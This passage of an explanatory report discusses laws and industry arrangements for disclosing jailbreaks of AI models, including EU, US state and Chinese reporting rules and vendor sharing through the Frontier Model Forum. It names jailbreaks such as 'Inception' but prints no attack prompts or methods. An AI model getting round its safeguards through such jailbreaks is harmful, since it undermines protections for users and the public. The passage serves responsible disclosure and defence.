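Most of the relevant laws require companies to report harm or active attacks, so they generally don't cover a jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it.

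| Rule | What a company has to report | Deadline | Does it cover a jailbreak with no known misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Generally no |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws in digital products that attackers are actively exploiting | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | No |
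| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Generally no |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Generally no |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | Vulnerabilities in a vendor's own products | Two days | Unclear |

The EU code, published in July 2025, is the most relevant to researchers. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as they follow certain rules. A signatory can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. That is close to CERT/CC's 45 days and much shorter than the confidential bounties, which require silence indefinitely. But a company can extend the delay if publication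 would materially increase a serious risk, which could easily apply to a biological jailbreak. The promise not to retaliate also doesn't clearly protect researchers whom the company hasn't accepted as evaluators.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties start in September 2026. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and publish information about flaws they have fixed. The act covers products with digital elements, so it may not apply to a chatbot that people use only through a website. It's also uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the act.

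California's law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law doesn't require the framework to set a deadline for fixing severe jailbreaks, but a developer that included one would have to meet it.

China's rules could complicate international coordination. Mosk explains that vendors must report vulnerabilities to a government ministry within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available, or share them with foreign organisations other than the vendor. If these rules cover jailbreaks, a researcher in China who found one in a Kimi model could tell Moonshot but not a foreign clearinghouse. A clearinghouse that warned Moonshot about a jailbreak that also works on Claude might also be informing the Chinese government. DeepSeek's claim that "Inception" was not an architectural vulnerability could also matter legally, though the company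 didn't connect it to these rules.

### Sharing between vendors

Vendors can warn each other without a law or a clearinghouse. The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to advanced AI. The members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement did not include X, DeepSeek or Mistral, three of the eight companies whose services appeared in CERT/CC's notice the following month.

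A warning through the Forum could be more useful than a public advisory, because it can include the full prompt. The receiving company can test the prompt on its own model the same day and add the examples to its classifier's training data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare this sharing to car companies exchanging crash data from self-driving vehicles. They want vendors to share jailbreak data routinely and to publish how much they use the agreement.

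A company that shares a jailbreak with other vendors reveals that its safeguards failed, and may help a competitor improve. It also has to trust every recipient to keep the prompt secret. But each company in a sharing group benefits from the others' reports, and a serious attack using any company's model could bring stricter rules for all of them.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether members share much. A researcher could report a jailbreak that works on two members' models to only one of them, then test the other model regularly. If the jailbreak stopped working on both at about the same time, that would suggest sharing, although the second company might have found the jailbreak independently. The test would leave the second company's users exposed, so it would be suitable only for a harmless jailbreak. The Forum could provide better evidence by publishing how many jailbreaks its members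 shared each year and how often a recipient found its own model vulnerable.
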